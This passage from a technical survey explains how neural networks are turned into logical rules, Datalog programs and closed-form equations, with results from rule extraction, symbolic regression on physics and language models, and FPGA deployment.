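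Since no weight is negative, switching an input on can never turn a yes into a no. A program therefore only has to find the minimal sets of inputs that are enough for a yes. In an article for AIhub, Ragno gives the example of a neuron with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5, whose rule "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃" has the same form as the loan rule. Such a rule is exact for yes-or-no inputs, because the neuron answers yes only when every input in at least one of these sets is on, and always does so then. To allow "not", the designer adds a second copy of each input with 0 and 1 swapped.

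The rule can be very long. If a neuron has 20 equal weights and needs any ten inputs to activate, there are 184,756 smallest sets of inputs that activate it. Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that extraction takes exponential time in the worst case, and they remove small weights during training to keep it manageable.

TELL was tested on the same four data sets as the entropy-based networks described earlier. Fidelity here is an F1 score comparing the rules' answers with the network's.

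| Task | TELL accuracy | TELL fidelity | Entropy-based network fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery in intensive care | 79.28% | 96.15% | 71.47% |
| Democracy indices | 92.50% | 97.56% | 87.44% |
| Odd or even digit | 99.85% | 99.98% | 41.03% |
| Bird species | 92.39% | 97.99% | 97.56% |

The entropy-based method's own paper reported 99.63% fidelity on the digits. The task has about as many odd digits as even ones, so changing the measure could hardly explain the drop to 41.03%. The comparison with rival methods therefore needs some caution.

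Ragno and colleagues report 100% fidelity for each output taken separately. The exact translation still scores only 96% because a classifier with several outputs picks the one with the highest score, and the rules give only a yes or no for each. If the rules for "recovers" and "dies" both give a yes, they don't show which score is higher.

Inputs that are not yes or no also weaken the guarantee. TELL learns a cut-off for each measurement, but the cut-off is gradual, so a condition counts as partly true when the value is close to it. On artificial data where the correct rule was "x₁ above 0.5, and either x₂ above 0.2 or x₃ above 0.7", the best TELL network gave cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. One rival network was more accurate than TELL (99.1% against 96.8%), but its extracted rule was only "x₁ above 0.5". Ragno and colleagues report the length of the rules only for this data set, where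 it averaged 3.4.

A readable layer can also serve as a surrogate for another model. Ragno's *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic* uses TELL to approximate the decisions of a separate graph network, so the formula matches the TELL layer exactly but the graph network only approximately. A talk on this work, *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, 2025), also presents a graph network that derives rules for its own decisions, which avoids the second model.

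Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, in *From MLPs to Logic*, likewise claim an "exact translation" of a trained network into logic. They fit a decision tree to the network's outputs and then rewrite the tree as rules. Later in the paper, they explain that only the rewriting is exact. On breast-cancer data, the network was 94% accurate and the full set of 14 rules was 89% accurate, so the two must have disagreed on at least 5% of cases. Deleting three rules raised accuracy to 92%, but may not have made the rules match the network more often.

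### Neural Logic Networks

TELL's neurons add up weights, and a program has to work out which combinations are large enough. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, use neurons that compute "and" and "or" themselves. In an "and" neuron, a weight of 1 means that the input must be true, −1 means that it must be false, and 0 means that it doesn't matter. Values in between express degrees of belief, so that training can adjust them gradually. The neuron multiplies together one factor for each input x with weight w:

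factor = 1 − w(1 − x) if w is positive or zero

factor = 1 − |w|x if w is negative

A weight of 1 gives the factor x, a weight of −1 gives 1 − x, and a weight of 0 gives 1. If all inputs are 0 or 1 and all weights are −1, 0 or 1, the product of these factors is 1 when every condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each neuron also has a bias for conditions missing from the data, and the match with logic is exact only if these biases have no effect. A layer of "and" neurons followed by a layer of "or" neurons gives an ordinary rule set.

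Training produces weights such as 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15. A program then tries 0 and either 1 or −1 for each weight in turn, and keeps the value that gives the lower error on the training data. The rules describe this rounded network, which may decide some cases differently from the unrounded one.

The table gives results averaged over five splits of each data set. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, is a reference point for how well a model can perform when it doesn't have to be readable.

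| Data set | F1 score | Number of rules | Conditions per rule | XGBoost's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8.0 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| Chess endgames | 99.3% | 9.2 | 5.6 | 99.3% |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 6.8 | 2.5 | 99.0% |
| MONK-2 (artificial puzzle) | 79.2% | 18.6 | 5.7 | 87.9% |
| Census income | 65.4% | 69.2 | 22.5 | 70.5% |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 94.2 | 12.1 | 66.9% |

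The tic-tac-toe network classified final boards by whether × had won, and it learned the eight winning lines exactly. The income model is just as logical in form, but it has more than 1,500 conditions in total and is less accurate than XGBoost.

The balance scale tips towards the side where weight times distance is greater. Perreault and colleagues point out that a rule set has no multiplication, so it could only reproduce this by listing all 625 cases. An equation would suit this problem much better.

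Exact rules can also be right for a reason the reader doesn't expect. In one early test, the network again classified every tic-tac-toe board correctly, but it had learned "no ○ on a diagonal" instead of "three × on a diagonal". The two rules are equivalent on the finished games in the data, but the first would classify an empty board as a win for ×.

### Łukasiewicz networks

Both designs lose exactness when an input lies between yes and no. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, has degrees of truth from 0 to 1 built in. Its basic operations are:

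x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x or y = min(1, x + y)

not x = 1 − x

A neuron that adds x and y, subtracts 1, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 computes the Łukasiewicz "and", which is max(0, x + y − 1). The upper limit has no effect because x and y are at most 1, so x + y − 1 is never above 1. When each input is 0 or 1, the neuron gives the usual truth table for "and". For inputs of 0.8 and 0.7 it gives 0.5, and for two inputs of 0.5 it gives 0. With a bias of 0 instead of −1, the same neuron computes "or".

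The weights must be whole numbers because of a theorem Robert McNaughton proved in 1951. The graph of any Łukasiewicz formula consists of flat pieces with whole-number slopes, joined without gaps, and every function of this kind with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 has a formula. A neuron with a weight of 0.8 has a slope of 0.8, so no formula matches it exactly unless training pushes the weight to a whole number such as 1.

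McNaughton's theorem guarantees an exact formula for every clipped neuron with whole-number weights and bias, but the practical method in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* directly recognises only simple "and" and "or" neurons. It splits the others into smaller neurons and, if no split matches, uses the closest formula. The output can therefore be approximate even when an exact formula exists.

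In the paper, Carlos Leandro compares three ways of driving weights to whole numbers. The first uses a fast training algorithm that sometimes ends close to whole numbers, the second rounds the weights during every calculation, and the third adds a penalty for fractional weights. In all the experiments on real and benchmark data, only the first produced a formula that needed no approximation, and it did so on MONK-3, a puzzle about cartoon robots. Under this formula, a robot belongs to the class if it has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, but it came from a single run. Over ten runs, the three methods averaged 71.4%, 63.2% and 47.2%, respectively.

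Leandro attributes the remaining 2.8% error to noise in the labels, but the puzzle's published definition suggests a different cause. A robot belongs to the class if its body is not octagonal and its jacket is not blue, or if it has a green jacket and holds a sword. The formula leaves out the second alternative, so it misclassifies octagonal robots with green jackets and swords. These make up 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%. The formula is faithful to a network that missed part of the rule, and it is short enough that a reader with the definition can find the error.

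A heart-disease formula uses 5 of 22 inputs. With all measurements scaled to between 0 and 1, it amounts to three lines of arithmetic:

p = max(0, 1 − blood pressure − ST depression − blocked vessels)

q = max(0, maximum heart rate − blocked vessels − asymptomatic chest pain)

disease = max(0, 1 − p − q)

ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace during exercise. Anyone can check a patient's result by hand, but the logical version is misleading if read as ordinary English. Łukasiewicz "and" adds up how far each condition falls short of 1, so p is zero for a patient with no blocked vessels whose blood pressure and ST depression are both at 0.5. Repeating a condition also changes the result. If x is 0.6, "x and x" is 0.2.

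Leandro reports 85.0% accuracy for this formula, but the paper's results table gives exactly 60.0% for all ten runs of the same training method on this data set. The 85.0% figure therefore can't come from those runs. A program that called everyone healthy would also score about 60%.

### Graph networks as Datalog programs

The designs so far are propositional, since each rule uses only one row of a table. Graph neural networks work on objects and the links between them. Each object has a list of numbers, which each layer updates using that list and those of the object's neighbours. A natural logical counterpart is Datalog, a database language whose programs are if-then rules with variables.

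Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, prove that certain graph networks are equivalent to Datalog programs. On any data set whatever, the network and a single round of the program's rules produce the same facts. The proof requires that:

- the weights are zero or positive, although biases may be negative;
- each layer combines the neighbours' numbers by taking the largest or by adding them up;
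- the function applied to the sum never decreases, never goes below zero and has no upper limit, which allows rectified linear units but not the S-shaped sigmoid function;
- a threshold turns the final numbers into yes or no.

Adding up neighbours seems to be an obstacle, because an object can have any number of them and a rule has a fixed number of variables. The solution is that, beyond a certain number, further neighbours cannot change the answer. Suppose a one-layer network approves applicants if 0.4 times the number of their guarantors who have repaid past loans is at least 1. Three such guarantors are enough, so the rule is:

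for all x: if there exist three different people y₁, y₂ and y₃ who are guarantors of x and have repaid, then approve(x)

If the weight were 0.01, the rule would need 100 variables and 4,950 statements that two of them stand for different people, even though the policy would differ only in its weight.

The rule's conditions always branch outwards from x like a tree, with at most as many steps as the network has layers. Separate branches cannot meet again, so such a network can't single out applicants whose guarantor is also their employer. It also can't learn "approve unless x has defaulted", because a new fact never cancels a conclusion. An auditor can rely on these limits without seeing the rules. This is useful because Tena Cucala and colleagues show only that a program could compute the rules in principle.

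In *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025) extend the result to networks that predict missing links between objects. For networks that take the largest neighbour value, their procedure lists every possible rule up to a maximum size and tests each one by running the network on a few tiny data sets. Their experiments used networks with two layers and 50 numbers per object. For a network of that size and ten kinds of link, the maximum would allow a single rule to have about a million variables. Short rules are still easy to test, and they found many that hold for their trained networks. Forbidding negative weights lowered performance only slightly, and sometimes raised it.

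Their theorem also reveals a weakness that might not show up in test scores. The rules describe the surroundings of x and of y separately, without checking that they connect. If such a network always identifies Ann as Cat's grandparent when Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cat's parent, it must also classify Ann as the grandparent of a child in an unrelated family with the same structure. The grandmother rule from inductive logic programming avoids this error because the same z appears in both of its conditions.

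### ReLU networks as arithmetic with cases

For ordinary networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), an exact formula is easy to write down. If z is a unit's weighted sum, its output y = max(0, z) is equivalent to:

(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0)

Using "and" to join these statements for all units with the equations for the weighted sums gives a formula of linear arithmetic, which combines sums and comparisons of real numbers. This works for any weights. The formula is idealised only in that it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds.

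For the small medical network described earlier, the formula would contain 48 of these case splits and all 1,234 weights and biases. A reader gains nothing, because the formula is the network in different notation. Choosing one case for every unit leaves a plain weighted sum of the inputs, but there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) possible combinations. Many of them can't occur because their cases contradict each other. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) arranges the cases as an exact decision tree whose tests can each involve several inputs. A program can use the formula to prove properties of the network, although the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of units.

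### Small binarised networks as decision diagrams

If the inputs and the neurons' outputs can only be 0 or 1, the network is a propositional formula. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi, 2020) turns such networks into decision diagrams, which are flow charts that test one input at a time and merge branches that continue in the same way. The diagram for the loan model has three tests. It first tests for high income and approves the applicants who have it. It then tests the others for home ownership, and the homeowners among them for long employment.

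Merging keeps the diagram of a single neuron small because only the running total matters. A neuron might take 256 black-or-white pixels as input, each with a weight of 1 or −1. After k pixels there are only k + 1 possible totals, so the diagram needs at most 32,896 tests to cover all 2²⁵⁶ images. But the diagram for a layer of neurons may have to track every neuron's total at once, and ten neurons with 100 possible totals each have up to 10²⁰ combinations.

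Shi and colleagues compiled small networks that classify handwritten digits. A person would learn little from reading the resulting diagram, which consists of thousands of tests on single pixels. But a program can use it to count exactly how many images lead to a given answer, which would be infeasible by trying the images one at a time.

### Transformers as sentences with majority quantifiers

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that any log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer about a text is equivalent to a sentence of first-order logic with an added majority quantifier. "Log-precision" means that the number of bits for each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. For a million words, this is a small multiple of 20 bits. The theorem covers a single pass through the network, whereas a chatbot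 makes one pass for every word or word fragment it writes.

The variables in these sentences stand for positions in the text, not for the people or things the text is about. "There exists a position i with the word 'refund'" is a first-order statement. The majority quantifier adds statements such as "for most positions i, the word at i is in capitals". Merrill and Sabharwal need it because a transformer can spread its attention evenly over a whole text and so detect a property that most words share. The sentences can also compare positions and refer to the binary digits of position numbers. They are first-order in the full sense, with several variables and relations between them.

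The same sentence works for texts of every length, so the theorem is useful for finding limits on what these transformers can do. If no sentence of this kind can express a task, no such transformer can perform it in one pass. The proof first describes the transformer as a circuit, so a sentence built this way would mostly describe arithmetic on binary digits rather than state a rule like "if the customer asks for a refund, apologise".

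The sentence would also have to be long for a model that has learned a lot, because there are only so many sentences of a given length and different behaviours need different sentences. If training has stored a billion bits of facts that affect the model's answers, the sentence must contain about a billion bits too. An auditor would then have an exact first-order description of the model, but it would be no easier to read than the weights.

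## Replacing network parts with closed-form equations

An exact formula for a large network is too long to read, so some researchers look for a short approximation. Equations also suit some problems, such as the balance scale, better than rules do. The usual tool is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data well. Researchers can apply it to a network's final outputs or to one of its internal parts.

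### How PySR searches for a formula

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a free program for symbolic regression. PySR stores each formula as an expression tree. In the tree for x₁ + 3.2, the plus sign is at the top, with x₁ and 3.2 on branches below it. PySR measures a formula's size by counting its nodes, three in this example, but users can make some operations count for more.

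PySR's search is evolutionary, like the one Kodavanti and colleagues use to find rule sets. By default, it keeps 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each. It repeatedly draws a few formulas from a population, compares how well they fit the data, and usually copies the best one with a change. A mutation alters one place in a formula's tree, such as turning x₁ + 3.2 into x₁ × 3.2. A crossover swaps branches between two trees, so x₁ + 3.2 and sin(x₂) × 5 can produce sin(x₂) + 3.2 and x₁ × 5. The new formula replaces the oldest member of the population instead of the worst, which stops a formula that does well early from filling the population with its modified copies.

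After each round of evolution, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically. It also tunes their constants with a standard numerical method, because random mutations would rarely find the right value for a constant such as 3.2. PySR doesn't simplify after every mutation, because a useless formula can be one mutation away from a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero but becomes x·x − x·y when a mutation changes one x to y.

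PySR returns the most accurate formula it has found at each size. This list is called the Pareto front, and somebody still has to choose from it. PySR suggests the formula with the highest score, which compares each formula with the next shorter one on the front:

score = ln(error of the shorter formula ÷ error of this formula) ÷ number of extra nodes

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) includes a front that shows how the choice works. The data come from a network that had learned an inverse-square force between particles separated by a distance r. In the table, m₂ is the mass of the other particle, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The table leaves out constant factors and an added constant, and the scores are calculated from the published errors.

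| Size | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The formula of size 18 has the best score. The next one has two more nodes but only 2% less error. The formula of size 16 scores almost as well as the one of size 18, so a slightly different scoring rule could have ranked it first.

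### Symbolic distillation

Tan and colleagues' software, SymTorch, uses PySR for symbolic distillation, which replaces a component of a trained network with formulas:

1. The user picks a component, runs the network on sample data, and records what goes into the component and what comes out.
2. PySR searches for formulas that calculate each output number from the inputs.
3. The user chooses a formula for each output, and SymTorch puts the formulas in the component's place.
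4. If the user wishes, the rest of the network trains further with the formulas fixed, so that its weights adjust to their errors.

Replacing one component at a time makes the search for equations much smaller. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) gives the example of a quantity that depends on 100 measurements through two unknown functions, f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)). If there are a billion candidate formulas for each function, a search for both at once covers 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network has already learned f and g as separate components, PySR can search for each one separately, for a total of two billion candidates. At a million formulas per second, the joint search would take about 32,000 years and the separate searches about half an hour.

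### Force laws from graph networks

The saving is only available if the network divides its work this way. Cranmer and colleagues encouraged this division by using graph networks to model systems of particles. In these networks, an edge function computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another component turns the sum into an acceleration. This mirrors Newtonian mechanics, in which the forces on a body add up.

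But the messages don't necessarily match the forces. Cranmer and colleagues used R², which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for none, to measure how closely the messages matched the true forces. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, R² was 0.004 when each message had 100 numbers and 0.993 when it had only two. Keeping all 100 numbers but adding a penalty that pushed most of them towards zero gave an R² of 0.990.

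Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of force and added a version that gradually prunes the messages from 100 numbers to two during training. They tried to find formulas for two message numbers per force, or eight in all. The pruned networks gave the correct form for all eight, although one formula contained a small extra constant and another covered only one direction. The networks with 100-number messages gave the correct form for four. Both versions predicted accelerations about equally well, with average errors of 23.8 and 24.1 for the inverse-square force, so nobody could have told from the test errors which network had the more readable component.

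The winning formula in the table above contains m₂ but not m₁, the mass of the particle that feels the force, even though the true force depends on both. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge function can compute accelerations directly, and dividing a force by m₁ cancels m₁ out. The other component then only has to pass on the sum of the accelerations. The predicted motion is the same whether the edge function computes forces or accelerations, so a formula can describe a component correctly and still look wrong to a reader who expects a force.

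The method also works on real data. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a graph network on 30 years of positions and velocities of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. PySR then found Newton's law of gravitation in the edge function. The researchers had not supplied the masses, but they had built Newton's second and third laws of motion into the network. They do not claim that PySR "uniquely obtains the perfect equation", because other definitions of accuracy and complexity are possible.

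### Solutions from ten data points

Tan and colleagues next used networks that each learned a physical system from only ten data points. Training also penalised each network for violating the differential equation that governs its system. The researchers then ran each trained network on 5,000 points and fitted a formula to its outputs.

| System | True solution | Formula from the network |
|---|---|---|
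| Heat in a rod | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two formulas are almost exact, and the third omits a small shift in timing and gets the frequency slightly wrong. Ten points were enough because the researchers already knew the differential equation, so the network and PySR only had to find its solution.

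### Formulas that beat the network

The Lorenz system is a set of three linked equations that behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly. Tan and colleagues randomly mixed its three variables to produce ten measurements. Their network compresses the ten measurements to three numbers, predicts how these change, and converts the result back. The researchers replaced the middle part, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, with three formulas.

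The original network was the most accurate on a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, with a mean squared error of 8.2. The version with formulas had an error of 15.7, which fell to 12.7 after the layers around the formulas were retrained. All three errors are very small compared with the variance of the data, about 8,600. Over 200 new trajectories with random starting points, both versions with formulas had substantially lower errors than the network. Tan and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted the single trajectory it was trained on.

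A physicist would prefer the formulas, but they leave out errors that an auditor of the network would need to find, as did the medical rules that were more accurate than their network. A formula that Cranmer and colleagues discovered for the density of dark matter in a simulation also generalised better than the network it came from, so the same caution applies.

### Formulas for a single decision

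When no short formula fits a whole model, a researcher can fit one to the model's behaviour near a single input. LIME, a popular method, does this with a weighted sum. SymTorch includes a variant, SLIME, that uses symbolic regression, so it can capture curves and products. Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight data sets, using five inputs from each, and found that SLIME's formulas matched the model more closely on average.

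Individual results were uneven. For three of the five cases in a data set of house prices, SLIME's R² was below zero, so a constant would have fitted the model's nearby outputs better. LIME did far worse, with values between −6.6 and −74. For one applicant in a data set on credit risk, SLIME matched the model's probability almost exactly, but the formula and the model gave the same decision for only 5% of similar invented applicants, with closer ones weighted more heavily. Such a formula reproduces the decision but is useless for working out what would have changed it.

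### A language model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues also treated an entire language model as the component. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the ones in a six-digit string, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. They then fitted formulas to its final answers. For the product of x₀ and x₁, the formula with the best score was:

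x₁ × (x₀ + 1 / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀))

The correct formula was on the front for every task except counting, but it never had the best score. Tan and colleagues conclude that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. For 484 × 726, for instance, one formula gives about 165 less than the true product of 351,384.

The formula suggests how large the errors are, but it's poor evidence of how they arise. PySR had to build any irregular pattern here from only addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials. The model probably doesn't calculate the sine of 484. As printed, the temperature formula gives about 32 °F for 30 °C instead of the correct 86 °F, so either the model's answers were far off or the formula is misprinted.

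Tan and colleagues suggest that the trouble with counting might be related to theoretical limits on transformers, including the theorem on majority quantifiers described earlier. But those limits concern tasks where the text can be arbitrarily long, so they can't explain a failure on six digits.

### Replacing layers in Qwen

In their last experiment, Tan and colleagues replaced feed-forward layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 such layers. Each layer takes in and puts out 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression. The researchers compressed the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighted sums of the original numbers that vary most. This left only eight formulas per layer for PySR to find.

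They measured the damage in perplexity, for which lower is better. A model that gave ten possible next tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 10. Qwen's was 10.79 before any changes. For comparison, they tested the model with the original layers and the same compression before and after them, and with those layers removed.

| Layers changed | Perplexity added by formulas | By compression alone | By removing the layers | Throughput gain with formulas |
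|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

Replacing one layer with formulas raises perplexity about as much as compression alone, so nearly all of the increase comes from the compression. When seven or ten layers are replaced, the formulas give much lower perplexity than the original layers with the same compression. This better performance also means that the formulas don't closely reproduce what those layers compute.

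Removing one layer raised perplexity by 0.565, and replacing it with formulas raised it by 0.444, so the formulas avoided only about a fifth of the increase caused by removal. The researchers also started with the layers whose replacement did the least damage. In the second of the 28 layers, formulas raised perplexity by about 1,982, compared with 4.8 for compression alone.

Tan and colleagues report that versions with up to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their measurements support this only up to four. The version with five replaced layers has the same perplexity (14.21) as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which runs 14% faster. Perplexities are only roughly comparable between models with different vocabularies, though. The formulas wouldn't help a reader much, since their variables are mixtures of 1,536 unnamed internal numbers.

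### A transformer without a single law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a very different result from Cranmer and colleagues on a similar physical problem. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force, and used PySR to fit formulas to those outputs.

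In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to the outputs of a simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This gave Newton's law for all five samples, so the search was able to find it.

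Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The experiment is good evidence that no single simple law describes the transformer's force outputs, but weaker evidence that it uses five laws, because PySR always returns some formula, even when nothing short fits well. A formula with a double cosine may just be the best fit PySR found to inaccurate outputs.

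The two networks also had very different designs. Cranmer and colleagues' graph network had a component for pairs of particles, and PySR fitted equations to that component. The transformer had no such component, and PySR fitted equations to its outputs instead. The transformer also received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no initial indication that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places.

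Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that these symbols were part of the problem. They trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to keep long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions each transformer could use. They then tested which physical quantities they could calculate as a weighted sum of the transformers' internal activity.

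| Past positions available | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer given two positions represented forces, as in Newton's account of planetary motion. The transformer given 100 represented the dimensions of an ellipse, as in Kepler's earlier account, and made more accurate predictions. Formulas fitted only to the predicted positions would probably look much the same for both, since both predict elliptical orbits.

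### A law the model uses or a summary of its outputs

An auditor therefore needs to know where a formula's data came from. A formula fitted to a model's final outputs describes what the model does on the sampled inputs, but many internal procedures could produce the same outputs. It can still be useful for predicting ordinary cases. A formula can also be very accurate without being a law. In *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression*, Kunjir, Popova and colleagues (2026) set out to find approximations, and their formula for the force needed to stretch a polymer chain is never more than 0.05% off.

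A formula fitted to an internal component gives more specific information, and replacing the component with the formula tests whether the rest of the network can work with it. This test gives causal evidence, whereas Liu and colleagues' readings show only that information about a force is present. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillators that also separates the two kinds of evidence, using two correlational and two causal criteria for claims about what a model computes internally. But a successful replacement means little if the network would also have worked without the component. The Qwen experiment is informative because it includes that comparison.

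Symbolic regression also becomes harder as the number of variables grows. Morales and Sheppard (2025), in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and that many existing methods return formulas that fit well but have the wrong form. Their method varies one input of a trained model at a time while holding the others fixed. It generates a candidate form for each input, such as c₁ log x₁ + c₂, and then merges these forms into one formula. This makes the search more manageable, but the method still has to combine the inputs one by one.

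Compression reduces the number of variables, as in the Lorenz and Qwen experiments, but it can't separate functions that a network has mixed together. Tan and colleagues warn that, without a suitable design, a network may spread one relationship over several components, so each formula describes only part of it. Their graph networks avoided this because the researchers knew in advance that forces act between pairs of particles. For large general-purpose models, researchers have no comparable knowledge to guide them. Liu and colleagues say that extracting simple laws from these models remains an open challenge, and that such laws may not exist in them.

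## Running a symbolic model in other languages and on other devices

A short formula or rule list contains only arithmetic, comparisons and words such as "and". Anyone can therefore retype it in another programming language and run it without a machine-learning library. Here is the loan rule as a Python function, with a for high income, b for home ownership and c for long employment:

```python
def approve(a, b, c):
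    return a or (b and c)
```

In SQL, the usual language of business databases, the same rule becomes a query that lists the applicants to approve:

```sql
SELECT name FROM applicants WHERE a OR (b AND c);
```

The two versions agree on all eight combinations of facts. But a program could also write out the small medical network in plain C, with its 1,234 weights and biases as constants, and that code would need no library either.

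### ONNX and PMML

Developers already have formats for moving models between systems. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a series of standard operations together with its weights, and a separate program such as ONNX Runtime can run the file. PMML is an older text format from the Data Mining Group, whose *PMML 4.4.1* covers neural networks as well as trees, scorecards and rule sets. According to Red Hat's *PMML model examples*, several platforms can use the same file if the programs that write and read it both follow the standard.

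Neither format makes a network readable, because the file still contains the same weights. Conversion can also introduce errors. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examines programs that convert models to ONNX, and counts any difference in output above 10⁻⁷ as a change in behaviour. Some converted models crashed, and a large fraction of the artificial test models gave different outputs, mostly after conversion from TensorFlow.

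A short rule needs no special program to run it, and it is much easier to review. A reviewer can compare the Python and SQL versions condition by condition. With 1,234 constants, a reviewer could confirm that two files contain the same numbers, but wouldn't notice if a number was wrong in both.

### Formulas on programmable chips

Formulas made Qwen only modestly faster, but the gains can be much larger on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Much of an FPGA consists of lookup tables, each of which typically stores a one-bit output for every combination of six input bits. It also has a limited number of built-in multipliers.

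Physicists use these chips at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where protons collide 40 million times a second and the first filter has about a microsecond to select what to keep. In *Symbolic Regression on FPGAs for Fast Machine Learning Inference*, Tsoi, Pol and colleagues (2023) classified simulated jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, by the type of particle that started them. They used PySR to find one formula for each of the five types, then assigned each jet to the type whose formula gave the highest score. The fastest versions took 5 nanoseconds (ns), compared with 65 ns for a network with three hidden layers, and had more than 90% of the network's accuracy. The network was right about 75% of the time, so the formulas' accuracy could be as low as 68%.

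PySR fitted the formulas to the true jet types, so they are a separate model, although Tsoi and colleagues describe them as approximating the network. How closely the formulas match the network is unknown.

A short formula can still run slowly on a chip. With 16-bit numbers, an addition or multiplication takes one clock cycle, a sine takes 8 and a tangent takes 48. In one experiment, Tsoi and colleagues made PySR measure a formula's size by these cycle counts, and it produced faster formulas of comparable accuracy.

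Ordinary neural networks can also run on an FPGA. The conversion program that Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) describe in *hls4ml* accepts them as well as symbolic models, and it can read ONNX files. However, large networks are difficult to fit onto the chip. According to *Accelerating Graph-based Tracking Tasks with Symbolic Regression* (2024), resources become tight at about 10,000 parameters.

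In *SymbolNet*, Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to images. They trained a network whose neurons compute operations such as sines and products, and pruned it until only a compact formula remained. The table compares their formulas with networks that they had already compressed by using 6-bit numbers and keeping about a tenth of the original weights. Scores are relative to the uncompressed network.

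| Task | Model | Time | Lookup tables | Multipliers | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet types | Network | 55 ns | 7,691 | 28 | 94.7% |
| Jet types | Formulas | 10 ns | 177 | 3 | 93.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Network | 4,000 ns | 29,417 | 216 | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Formulas | 125 ns | 7,592 | 160 | 85.3% |
| House numbers, 1 or 7 | Network | 5,200 ns | 27,407 | 77 | 94.0% |
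| House numbers, 1 or 7 | Formula | 195 ns | 3,029 | 38 | 94.5% |

The formulas save space, but their speed advantage on images is partly due to how the networks receive their input. The formulas receive all their pixels at once. The digit network probably reads one pixel per clock cycle, since it accepts a new image every 788 cycles and each image has 784 pixels. At 5 ns per cycle, reading an image would take about 3,900 of the network's 4,000 ns.

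Some of the jet formulas are easy to read, such as 0.43 · e^(−6.9C²), where C is a single measure of the jet's structure. The digit formulas are hard to read even in a simpler set with 80% accuracy, where the formula for the digit 0 contains about 40 weighted pixel values.

### Networks of logic gates

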